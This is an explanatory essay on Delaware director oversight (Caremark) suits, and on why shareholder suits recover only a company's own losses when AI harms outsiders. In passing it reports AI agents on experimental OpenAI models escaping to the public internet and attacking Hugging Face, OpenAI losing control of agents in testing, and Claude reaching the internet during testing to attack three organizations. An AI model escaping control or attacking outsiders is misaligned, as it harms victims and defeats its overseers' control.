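# Whose loss counts when AI harms outsiders: the corporate-loss requirement in director oversight suits

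## What is a derivative oversight suit, and who receives the money?

When a company's product kills people, the victims' families can sue the company for their own losses, and its shareholders can sue its directors, on the company's behalf, for what the deaths cost the company. Lawyers call the shareholders' action a derivative suit. If it accuses the directors of failing to watch over a grave risk, it is an oversight claim, or Caremark claim, after the 1996 Delaware decision that gave the duty its modern form. Delaware law matters because a large share of big American companies are incorporated there, and the law of the state of incorporation governs directors' duties wherever the company operates.

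In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes into its flight, killing all 157 people aboard. The same failure had brought down a Lion Air 737 MAX five months earlier, killing 189. The law professors Aneiros and Woody point out in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect* that shareholders, not the bereaved, were the plaintiffs in the later litigation against Boeing's directors. The shareholders sued over harm to Boeing rather than over their own losses.

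The two lawsuits rest on different duties. A bereaved family relies on the manufacturer's duty to the people who use its products. Directors, as directors, owe their duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and a passenger cannot enforce those duties. If a court ordered directors to pay $100 million in a derivative suit, the company would receive the money. A shareholder with one percent of the stock would be perhaps $1 million richer on paper, before legal fees. The passenger's family would get nothing from the suit, and neither would any other outsider, meaning anyone the company has harmed other than as a shareholder.

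### How the suit works

A claim for compensation is a kind of property. If directors damage a company by breaching their duties, the claim against them belongs to the company, and because the board runs the company, the board decides what to do with it. The judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), usually known as the SolarWinds case, called such claims "litigation assets", which the board controls like any other asset. (The Court of Chancery is the state's trial court for company disputes, and its judges sit without juries.)

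That arrangement works well enough when a supplier has cheated the company. It fails when the wrongdoers sit on the board, because directors will rarely vote to sue themselves. So a shareholder may bring the claim on the company's behalf. The directors are the real defendants. The court papers also name the company as a "nominal defendant", even though it receives the money if the suit succeeds.

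Before the suit can proceed, the Court of Chancery's Rule 23.1 requires the shareholder either to ask the directors to sue or to set out particular facts showing that asking would be futile. In oversight cases, plaintiffs usually argue that asking would be futile because at least half of the current directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability and so could not judge the request impartially. The court therefore examines the strength of the case closely before hearing any evidence, and most oversight suits end at this stage.

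Shareholders prepare for the suit by inspecting company books and records, especially board minutes, under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. When a court decides whether the suit may continue, it accepts the specific facts the plaintiffs allege and draws reasonable inferences in their favor. A win at this stage therefore allows the plaintiffs to continue but does not prove their allegations.

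A company typically cannot reimburse its directors for a derivative settlement or judgment, as Aneiros and Woody explain. If it could, it would be paying itself. Directors rely instead on directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which pays claims up to a limit.

### The duty to oversee

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for employee wrongdoing. The rule gave boards considerable freedom to remain uninformed about such wrongdoing.

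Chancellor Allen (1996) narrowed that room in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark was a health-care company under investigation for paying doctors who referred patients to it. It pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $250 million in all, including $29 million in criminal fines and $98.5 million to private insurers. Shareholders wanted the directors to cover these sums, and later added complaints about legal fees and a business that Caremark had to sell at a loss. Allen had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, and he thought it very unlikely that the directors had breached any duty. The settlement consisted of compliance reforms. The plaintiffs had dropped their initial request that directors who were also officers give up stock options.

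Allen's account of the duty lasted. It requires a board to make a good-faith judgment that the company has an information and reporting system able to tell the board what it needs to know. Allen described the shareholders' theory as one of "directorial liability for corporate loss", meaning loss that the company itself suffers. Allen called this theory possibly the hardest in corporate law on which to win a judgment, and required a sustained or systematic failure of oversight for liability.

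Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The failure came to light through a fraud whose victims had held accounts at one of its branches. Justice Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out two forms of oversight failure:

- The directors utterly failed to put any reporting or information system or controls in place.
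- They had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of risks or problems that needed their attention.

Under either form, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. AmSouth's shareholders could not show this, and Holland wrote that they were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith." The bank had a compliance department of nineteen professionals, and the officer in charge of this area had briefed the board every year for five years. The shareholders also conceded that the directors had seen no red flags, meaning warnings of the trouble that followed.

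Plaintiffs relying on the second form usually look for red flags that reached the board. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* gives the example of AmerisourceBergen, whose subsidiary was illegally repackaging cancer drugs. The directors had years of warnings, including a Department of Justice subpoena. The company incurred $885 million in penalties, and in 2020 the Court of Chancery found a substantial likelihood that the directors were liable.

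In 2015, the ice cream company Blue Bell Creameries had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. After noting the deaths in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) described the harm at issue in the suit: "Less consequentially, but nonetheless important for this litigation, stockholders also suffered losses." Blue Bell had shut its plants, run short of cash and accepted rescue financing that diluted the existing owners. The shareholder who sued had obtained the board's minutes. The company received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, and that year's minutes record no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

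The lower court had dismissed the case because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside auditors and regular government inspections. Strine and the other justices disagreed, holding that these showed managers following routine requirements but were little evidence of whether the directors had tried to keep themselves informed. For a company that makes essentially one product, which people eat, food safety was "mission critical", and a board that makes no effort to learn about such a risk has not acted in good faith. Strine asked only whether the board had made a good-faith effort to have a monitoring system, not whether the system had worked well.

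The decision set off a wave of oversight claims, which the SolarWinds opinion said have "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain." *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira 2025) describes a related claim, which courts often group with the two forms from *Stone*, against directors who approve a business plan that makes its profits by breaking the rules. It also notes that basic questions remain open, including which test of causation applies and how to calculate damages. One reason is that hardly any of these cases reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, and was perhaps the first against a director of a public company to do so, according to Yehonatan Shiman (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026). The Blue Bell trial finished only in late March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

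### Why bad faith decides whether there is money

The damages depend on whether the directors acted in bad faith. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute allows a company's charter to exempt directors from money damages for breach of the duty of care, and such clauses are very common. Where a charter has one, directors pay no damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or acts not in good faith.

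The shareholders in *Caremark* had sued for breach of the duty of care, and the directors replied that the charter protected them. In *Stone*, Holland placed oversight failure under the duty of loyalty, reasoning that a director who knowingly ignores a duty is not being loyal to the company. The charter clause therefore could not block the claim, but shareholders had to prove what the directors knew. The Delaware courts recognize bad faith where directors act for some purpose other than the company's interests, intend to break the law, or consciously disregard a known duty to act. Oversight claims generally depend on conscious disregard.

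Directors seldom write down that they have decided to ignore a danger, so judges have to infer it. Shapira lists what judges consider, such as how central the risk was to the business, how closely past warnings matched the eventual harm and how clear the broken legal obligation was. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed another suit against Boeing's directors, over a door plug that blew out of one of its jets in January 2024. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, concluded from the ruling that bad faith is hard to plead even after an event that makes headlines. The law firm Wachtell Lipton noted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) that after the 737 MAX crashes Boeing had overhauled its oversight of aircraft safety and created a board committee for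 it.

### Harm without lawbreaking

The SolarWinds case shows how much a board can neglect without owing anything. SolarWinds sold network-management software. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. At its lowest, the stock was down almost 40 percent. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack. They also found that the company had been using the password "solarwinds123".

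Vice Chancellor Glasscock dismissed the suit. Nobody had told the directors about the password. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one had received a briefing on it. Glasscock called the reporting "subpar", but that pointed to carelessness, which the charter excused. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for the reasons Glasscock had given.

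The part of the opinion with the widest consequences concerns which failures can support an oversight claim. Glasscock observed that these claims had historically succeeded only when a company had violated "positive law", meaning binding statutes and regulations. The plaintiffs could not identify any that SolarWinds had broken. The securities regulator's guidance dealt with disclosure, and the stock exchange's guide to cybersecurity was not binding. The claim therefore concerned business risk, the ordinary hazard of choosing how to run a company. Delaware judges do not want to grade such choices in hindsight, when every failed gamble looks foolish. An earlier court had dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

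Whether the duty extends to business risk is still an open question in Delaware. Glasscock could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for bad faith about such a risk, but no Delaware court had yet imposed liability on that basis. He also doubted that a crime by outside hackers was connected closely enough to anything the board had done. Sultanian (2026) reports in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* that the Court of Chancery ruled similarly in a 2026 case, *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*. It held that the duty is about compliance inside the company and does not extend to detecting misconduct by third parties.

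Under these rulings, shareholders may have an oversight claim if their company injures thousands of outsiders while breaking a safety regulation, but may have none if it injures the same people through lawful conduct, however large the company's own losses. This gap matters most for new technologies, because the rules for them tend to come late.

In May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had adjudicated an oversight claim about AI risk. In June, Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, likewise found no final decision applying the duty of oversight to failures of AI governance. They expect judges to apply the existing principles unchanged. The law professor Pierluigi Matera agrees that the standard will stay the same, but argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight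 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the evidence will change. For instance, if a board learns that its automated monitoring is missing problems, that news could itself be a red flag.

The Stanford essay is more cautious, treating the safety of self-improving AI as a plausible candidate for "mission critical" status at a company that depends on it, while noting that no court has said so and that *Marchand* involved physical danger in a heavily regulated industry. For a company whose main product is an AI model, showing that safety is central to the business looks easier than finding a law the company broke. One possibility is California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to send the state periodic summaries of their assessments. A board that knowingly let the company violate those requirements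 would look more like Blue Bell's than like SolarWinds's. But a developer could file every document on time and still cause a disaster, and its shareholders would then have to persuade a Delaware judge that directors' oversight duty also covers business risk.

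## Why can the suit not recover harm done to outsiders?

Even if a shareholder proves that an AI company's directors ignored a deadly risk in bad faith, the suit recovers only what the company lost. Delaware judges reach this result by asking whose injury the suit is about.

### Two questions from a delayed merger

In 2000 Credit Suisse was buying out the minority shareholders of an American investment bank, Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, at $90 a share. The two banks agreed to delay the closing by 22 days. Two of the shareholders, Patrick Tooley and Kevin Lewis, sued the directors for what the money would have earned during the delay. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, reasoning that the delay had affected all shareholders equally, so any claim belonged to the company.

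Chief Justice Veasey (2004), in *Tooley et al. v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jennette, Inc. et al*, agreed that the complaint should fail but threw out the reasoning. Courts had been looking for a "special injury" that set the plaintiff apart from other shareholders, and Veasey thought this had only confused them. From then on judges were to ask two questions:

- Who suffered the alleged harm, the company or the suing shareholders individually?
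- Who would receive the benefit of any recovery or other remedy, the company or those shareholders?

If the answer to both questions is the company, the suit is derivative and the money goes to the company. To sue directly, shareholders must show that the directors broke a duty owed to them, and that they can win without proving injury to the company. A fall in the share price does not meet that test, since the shares have fallen only because the company is worth less. Tooley and Lewis had neither kind of claim, because they had alleged no injury to the bank and had no right to payment until the buyer accepted their shares.

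An outsider cannot be the answer to either question. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a recent example. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. If an OpenAI shareholder sued the directors over the attack, a judge would ask whether OpenAI or the shareholder had suffered the harm, and Hugging Face is neither. Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit against OpenAI, under the laws that protect anyone against a break-in. A shareholder could bring a derivative suit for whatever the attack ends up costing OpenAI, including any penalties California wins.

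Suppose that one of OpenAI's shareholders also ran a business that the agents damaged. She could sue OpenAI for that damage as any other victim could, but owning stock would not strengthen her claim. If her stock lost value because the attack cost OpenAI money, only OpenAI could recover the loss, and she would benefit through her shares.

### The shareholder who sued for the whole economy

James McRitchie based a lawsuit against Meta's directors on the fact that shareholders own more than one company's stock. He argued that directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, and that because sensible investors diversify, a judge should assume that a stockholder owns a slice of the whole market. That stockholder's returns follow the economy, so in his view directors must not enrich their own company at the economy's expense.

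If Meta earned an extra $1 billion from a practice that cost other listed companies $3 billion, a fund that owned one percent of every listed company would gain $10 million on its Meta stock and lose $30 million on the rest. An investor who owned only Meta stock would just gain. The $3 billion is an externality, a cost that falls on others instead of the party that causes it. Pollution is the usual example.

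McRitchie presented Meta as the obvious company to sue. Institutional investors held 75 percent of its publicly traded stock, while Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company and owned about $67.6 billion of its shares. Citing press reports on leaked internal documents, McRitchie alleged that Meta knew Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. He also alleged that it had changed Facebook's algorithm and that, according to internal memos, the change made the site "an angrier place". In 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own stock, compared with the $5 billion it cited for safety. Its risk managers considered harm to communities only when it threatened Meta.

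The plaintiff sued Meta's directors, including Zuckerberg. He sued Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg as officers, and Zuckerberg as controlling shareholder. He also framed his theory as an oversight claim, arguing that Meta had no system for monitoring the damage it did to its shareholders' other investments and that the newspaper stories were red flags. The defendants agreed that they ran Meta for the sake of its own value, but argued that Delaware law required them to.

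Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, dismissed the case but rejected several of Meta's arguments. McRitchie's complaint was that Meta's stock had gone up by harming others, so the gain did not defeat his claim. The charter clause that protects careless directors would not have helped the defendants either, because directors who knowingly pursue the wrong goal may be acting in bad faith. The case would have gone forward if McRitchie had been right about whose interests the directors had to serve.

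Laster held that he was wrong. Directors serve shareholders only in their role as investors in that one company, a view Laster called the single-firm model. No Delaware decision had stated this outright, which Laster thought was because it was too basic to mention: "Fish don't talk about water." But he found it implicit in a long series of cases.

In the 1986 *Revlon* case, the company's directors had favored a buyer partly because it promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had recently issued to its own shareholders. Many of the noteholders were probably still shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless held that the directors had been disloyal, because they had protected these people's interests as noteholders when their duty was to get the best price for the stock.

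Other cases involved shareholders who had worked for the company. Ernest Nagy was the chief executive of a company and owned 15 percent of it when the majority owners had him fired. He won damages under his employment contract, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the firing had not breached any duty owed to him as a shareholder. In another case, a company used a contractual right to buy back its retired executives' shares for $162.46 each, shortly before a sale that would bring the remaining shareholders about $700 a share. The court held that the directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty in the buyback. A shareholder injured by the company's AI is in much the same position. Her injury has nothing to do with her shares, so the directors' duty to shareholders does not cover it.

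People who own no shares have less to argue with. In *Gheewalla* (2007) the court held that directors of a solvent company owe duties only to the company and its shareholders, and Laster read this as covering customers, suppliers and employees as well as the creditors who had sued. (Creditors of an insolvent company may bring derivative suits, but only on the company's behalf.)

Takeover cases also suggest that directors do not work for diversified investors. A diversified investor often owns stock in both the buyer and the target, so most of what the investor gains from a high price as a shareholder in the target is lost as a shareholder in the buyer. If directors worked for such investors, judges would have little reason to care how good a price the target's board obtained, yet price is central to those cases. Judges also treat a director's large shareholding as a good sign. Under McRitchie's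 theory, it would be a conflict of interest, and Meta's directors would have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

Laster traced the rule to early nineteenth-century New York, where a judge in 1832 held directors personally liable for willfully misapplying company funds. The case involved men who had set up a coal company and then speculated in stocks with its capital. Laster reasoned that shareholders entrust money to one firm, and the directors' job is to make that firm more valuable over the long term. Directors may consider outsiders as a means to that end, and Laster thought they should, because a company that keeps harming the wider economy risks becoming a pariah.

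*McRitchie* is a trial court decision, but a shareholder trying to get it reversed would have to overcome a good deal of Delaware Supreme Court precedent.

### Leaving externalities to other law

Laster thought McRitchie's best argument was that the single-firm model encourages companies to push costs onto others. He called this "a serious concern" and said the real question was how best to deal with it. Legislatures can ban a harmful activity, tax it or subsidize its competitors. Laster relied on articles by Strine, the judge who later wrote the Blue Bell decision. Strine had argued that companies will seek profit by every legal means and that society should respond with strong regulation.

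Corporate law does back that regulation up. In Delaware, a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal to the company, even if the profit is larger than the fine. Delaware judges reject the argument, made by some scholars, that a company may treat a fine as the price of a profitable violation. Laster doubted that Delaware could do much more, because a company that disliked stricter duties could incorporate in another state.

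Governments and outsiders are already using other laws against AI developers. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack for civil penalties and court orders. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a San Francisco court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. None of these plaintiffs is suing as a shareholder or has to show that any of the companies lost money.

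Laster's answer depends on other areas of law protecting outsiders well enough, and for AI that is doubtful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that Anthropic's founders believed AI companies "have yet to be limited from the outside" by the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. California's SB 53 and similar rules have since narrowed the gap, but they target particular dangers, and a new system may pose a different one. Laster noted that Strine, since leaving the bench, has written that corporate power makes outside regulation much less effective and has become more sympathetic to people who want to change corporate law instead.

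### Would a duty to diversified shareholders work?

The case for a wider duty is strongest for companies whose failure would damage everyone else. The law professors John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon made it for large banks in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). When such a bank collapses, its diversified shareholders lose money both on the bank and on the rest of their portfolios. Directors who pursue only the bank's stock price therefore serve even their own shareholders badly. The same could be true of an AI developer. If one of its systems disabled payment networks or power grids, a pension fund might lose far more on its other holdings than on the developer's stock. As a compromise, McRitchie asked the court to try his rule first on "systemically significant" companies such as Meta.

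Laster reviewed the scholarship, including work McRitchie had not cited, and found little support for a legal duty. Gordon and another law professor, John Coffee, had argued that big funds should use their votes to protect their whole portfolios and that directors who complied would not be liable, but neither said directors had to comply. Henry Hu endorsed a diversified-investor rule in 1990 and withdrew his endorsement the following year.

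Richard Booth, whom McRitchie cited, opposed the idea that directors should serve shareholders' whole portfolios, mainly because directors could not apply it. A company's stock is held in thousands of portfolios with different holdings and goals. A decision that helps one fund may hurt another, and directors have no way to choose between them.

Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock pointed out that investors who own every company in an industry gain if the companies stop competing, cut output and raise their prices. Directors who managed for those investors would therefore harm the public. Kahan and Rock also doubted that people who cannot agree on a policy as voters would agree more easily as shareholders.

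Booth's objection is somewhat weaker for catastrophic risk, since very few portfolios would gain from an economic collapse. But a judge would still have to estimate how much a developer's decisions had reduced the value of everything else its shareholders owned, and no court has a settled way to do that.

Even with better measurement, a duty to diversified investors would protect outsiders only to the extent that their suffering affects the stock market. The teenagers in McRitchie's complaint would have received nothing even if he had won. Harm to someone with no savings, in a country with no stock exchange, would hardly count.

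### Do the victims matter anyway?

Outsiders' injuries may still influence which suits survive. In *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Claire Hill observes that the most successful oversight claims have involved vivid harm to third parties, such as Boeing's crashes and Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream. She suggests that such harm is a plausible rationale for the whole doctrine. In her view, directors must watch for dangers to third parties that could badly damage the company, even if no one breaks a law.

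Hill's theory would help with the gap that the SolarWinds case exposed, since it would cover an AI developer that caused a disaster while complying with every rule. She accepts that judges worry about scaring directors away from sensible risks, but she replies that the duty concerns process, so a board that seriously considers a danger is safe from liability even if it decides wrongly. She also expects much of the effect to come from judges describing good conduct in their opinions rather than from awards of damages.

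The pattern she describes is real, but it rests on few cases, and judges have not adopted it as a rule. The claim over the SolarWinds hack failed even though the hack affected thousands of customers. Boeing and Blue Bell also have a simpler explanation. When a product can kill people, a board can hardly claim not to have known that safety was central to the business. The deaths make bad faith easier to infer, which helps a shareholder suit proceed.

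Hill's own version keeps the corporate-loss requirement, since the danger has to be one that would significantly damage the firm.

### Public benefit corporations

Laster ended by pointing out that founders who agreed with McRitchie could write his rule into their company's charter, and he drafted some sample clauses. One would have limited the company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. Delaware also has a ready-made form for founders who want directors to consider outsiders. Section 365(a) of the corporation statute, in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires the board of such a company to balance three things:

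- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct;
- the public benefit named in the company's charter.

Someone injured by the company's AI system would plainly be materially affected.

Two of the leading AI developers are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a stock market listing, defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

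Google's parent and Meta are ordinary companies rather than public benefit corporations. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, reported that the public benefit corporations already trading on the stock market were all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. The names of SpaceX's AI companies in the San Francisco complaint do not include the public benefit label, although Delaware allows a public benefit corporation to leave it out.

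A noble mission alone does not change directors' duties. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" alongside Anthropic's. DeepMind's comes from its website and Anthropic's from its certificate of incorporation, and only the certificate binds the board.

#### Whom the directors answer to

The balancing duty does not solve the whole problem, because outsiders cannot enforce it. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Victims of an Anthropic or OpenAI system therefore cannot sue the directors for failing to balance, which leaves them in the same position as victims of an ordinary company.

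Shareholders can sue, but the board has a good deal of protection. If the directors were informed and had no personal stake in a decision, it satisfies their duties unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", and few decisions are that bad. Because the protection refers to a "decision", shareholders could argue that a board that never considered a danger did not make one. That would bring the claim close to an oversight claim.

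Section 365(c) would then limit their claim. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the company's charter says otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the charter clause that excuses careless directors. If neither exception applies and the company has the usual clause, its directors pay no damages for a failure to balance.

#### Who can sue, and for what

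Section 367 also lets shareholders enforce the balancing duty only if together they own at least two percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough where that is less than two percent. For a company worth $1 trillion, a listing would therefore make the duty much easier to enforce, reducing the stock plaintiffs need from around $20 billion to $2 million.

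The 2019 version of the section, Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits. Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) explains that the current threshold also applies to individual suits and every other kind.

The statute does not name a remedy. Suppose the board of a public benefit corporation releases a profitable model without considering the people it might hurt, and shareholders with enough stock sue. Damages look unlikely because the company has made money so far and section 365(c) probably protects the directors. The more useful remedies would be a declaration that the board had failed to balance the required interests, or an injunction requiring it to reconsider or hold back the release. Such an order might protect outsiders if it came early enough, but it would not compensate anyone already hurt.

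Both companies also rely on bodies other than courts to oversee their directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its public benefit corporation under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign site, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. These bodies can replace directors who neglect the public, but doing so does not compensate the people who were harmed.

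Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can still bring an ordinary oversight claim, because the rest of Delaware's corporation statute applies to these companies and the ownership threshold covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty. Someone with a single share in Anthropic or OpenAI could accuse the directors of ignoring a grave risk in bad faith. The statements that public benefit corporations must give their shareholders at least every two years might help, since they must cover how the company has promoted the interests of the people it affects. But to recover damages, the shareholder would have to show what the harm to those people had cost the company.

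## How does harm to outsiders become a loss to an AI company?

When an AI company's system hurts someone, the company loses money only if others make it pay or stop doing business with it. If no regulator, victim, customer or investor reacts to a disaster, the company has no loss for a derivative suit to recover.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has an AI system that causes $40 billion of harm to outsiders. The developer pays $6 billion in fines, settlements and costs, and loses another $4 billion of business value. A shareholder who proves everything against the directors can claim at most $10 billion for the company. The other $30 billion, three quarters of the harm, stays out of the suit. The victims receive less than $6 billion from the developer, because part of that money goes to governments and lawyers, and the $4 billion of lost business compensates nobody.

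In *Directors' Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company's Cybersecurity*, the law professor Arlen (2025) lists the main ways a scandal costs a company money: government enforcement, private lawsuits, lost customers, and regulators shutting the company out of a market. Arlen adds that the shareholder must generally trace the loss to the legal violation on which the oversight claim is based.

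### Fines

A company pays a fine only if a legislature has prohibited what it did and a regulator with power over the company finds out and decides to act. Often, at least one of these conditions is not met. Arlen notes that governments detect and punish corporate crime so rarely that many companies can profit from it.

The laws written for advanced AI also cap penalties at low amounts. The table compares these caps with the $40 billion of harm in the example. The European figure assumes that the developer has worldwide sales of $20 billion a year.

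| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 0.0075% at the higher figure |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1.5% |

One disaster could involve several violations, but even a hundred at California's maximum fine would cost a developer only $100 million. SB 53 fines developers for breaches such as ignoring their published safety frameworks or failing to report a serious incident, so a developer that complied with the law and still caused a catastrophe would owe nothing under it.

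The European limit grows with the company's sales, not with the harm. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with sales below €500 million. A developer would need $200 billion in annual sales before a single European fine could reach $6 billion.

Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same template and adding mandatory independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (Dougherty, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Only state authorities can enforce the law, and the bill gave private parties no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

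#### The European investigations

The first test of the European penalties may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). One would concern the Hugging Face attack, and the other a summer incident in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission could open proceedings in December or wait until January. It has publicly confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

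The Commission's AI Office sent those requests in October because it decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews story. It asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, and whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU.

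Both incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already disputing the law's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, their shareholders will have no fine to recover and will lack the legal violation that an oversight claim normally needs. Each company would still have paid lawyers to answer the Commission, but it would be hard to blame the directors for that bill if the company had complied with the law.

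#### Counting violations in California

The size of a penalty can be uncertain, as in California's suit over the Hugging Face attack. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The defendants are OpenAI's operating company and its nonprofit foundation.

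The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The operating company would owe $200,000 if a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $6 billion if the judge found that OpenAI had misled 2.4 million users and counted each user as a violation. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

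### Judgments and settlements

Lawsuits could shift far more of the victims' losses to the developer than fines do, because compensation rises with the injury. Victims usually have to show that the developer was careless or sold a defective product, that this caused their injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind.

An old rule can help victims prove that a company was careless. American judges ask what a reasonable company would have done, which may be more than is customary in its industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about cargo lost because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the owner was liable because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer could likewise be careless even if its safeguards matched its rivals'. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards,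 such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk, could help judges decide what is reasonable.

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm", though a plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relies on this provision in a suit that accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer crime law through the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

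Victims could get compensation more easily under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Whether it should apply to companies that deploy AI agents is still "a live legal question", according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which warns that companies unable to insure the risk might avoid using agents at all. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but its new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, and does not require the injured person to prove carelessness. Courts applying it will consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

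#### Harm that the law does not compensate

Victims may have no legal claim for a large part of a catastrophe's cost. In many American states, people usually cannot sue a careless stranger over a purely financial loss, one that involves no injury or property damage. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019.

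Suppose an AI agent disabled a power grid for a week. A patient injured when a ventilator failed could sue, and perhaps so could a shop whose freezers broke. A shop that only lost business because customers stayed away would probably have no negligence claim. If losses of that last kind made up $25 billion of the $40 billion in the example, the developer's liability to victims could not exceed $15 billion, even if every other victim won.

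#### The claims so far

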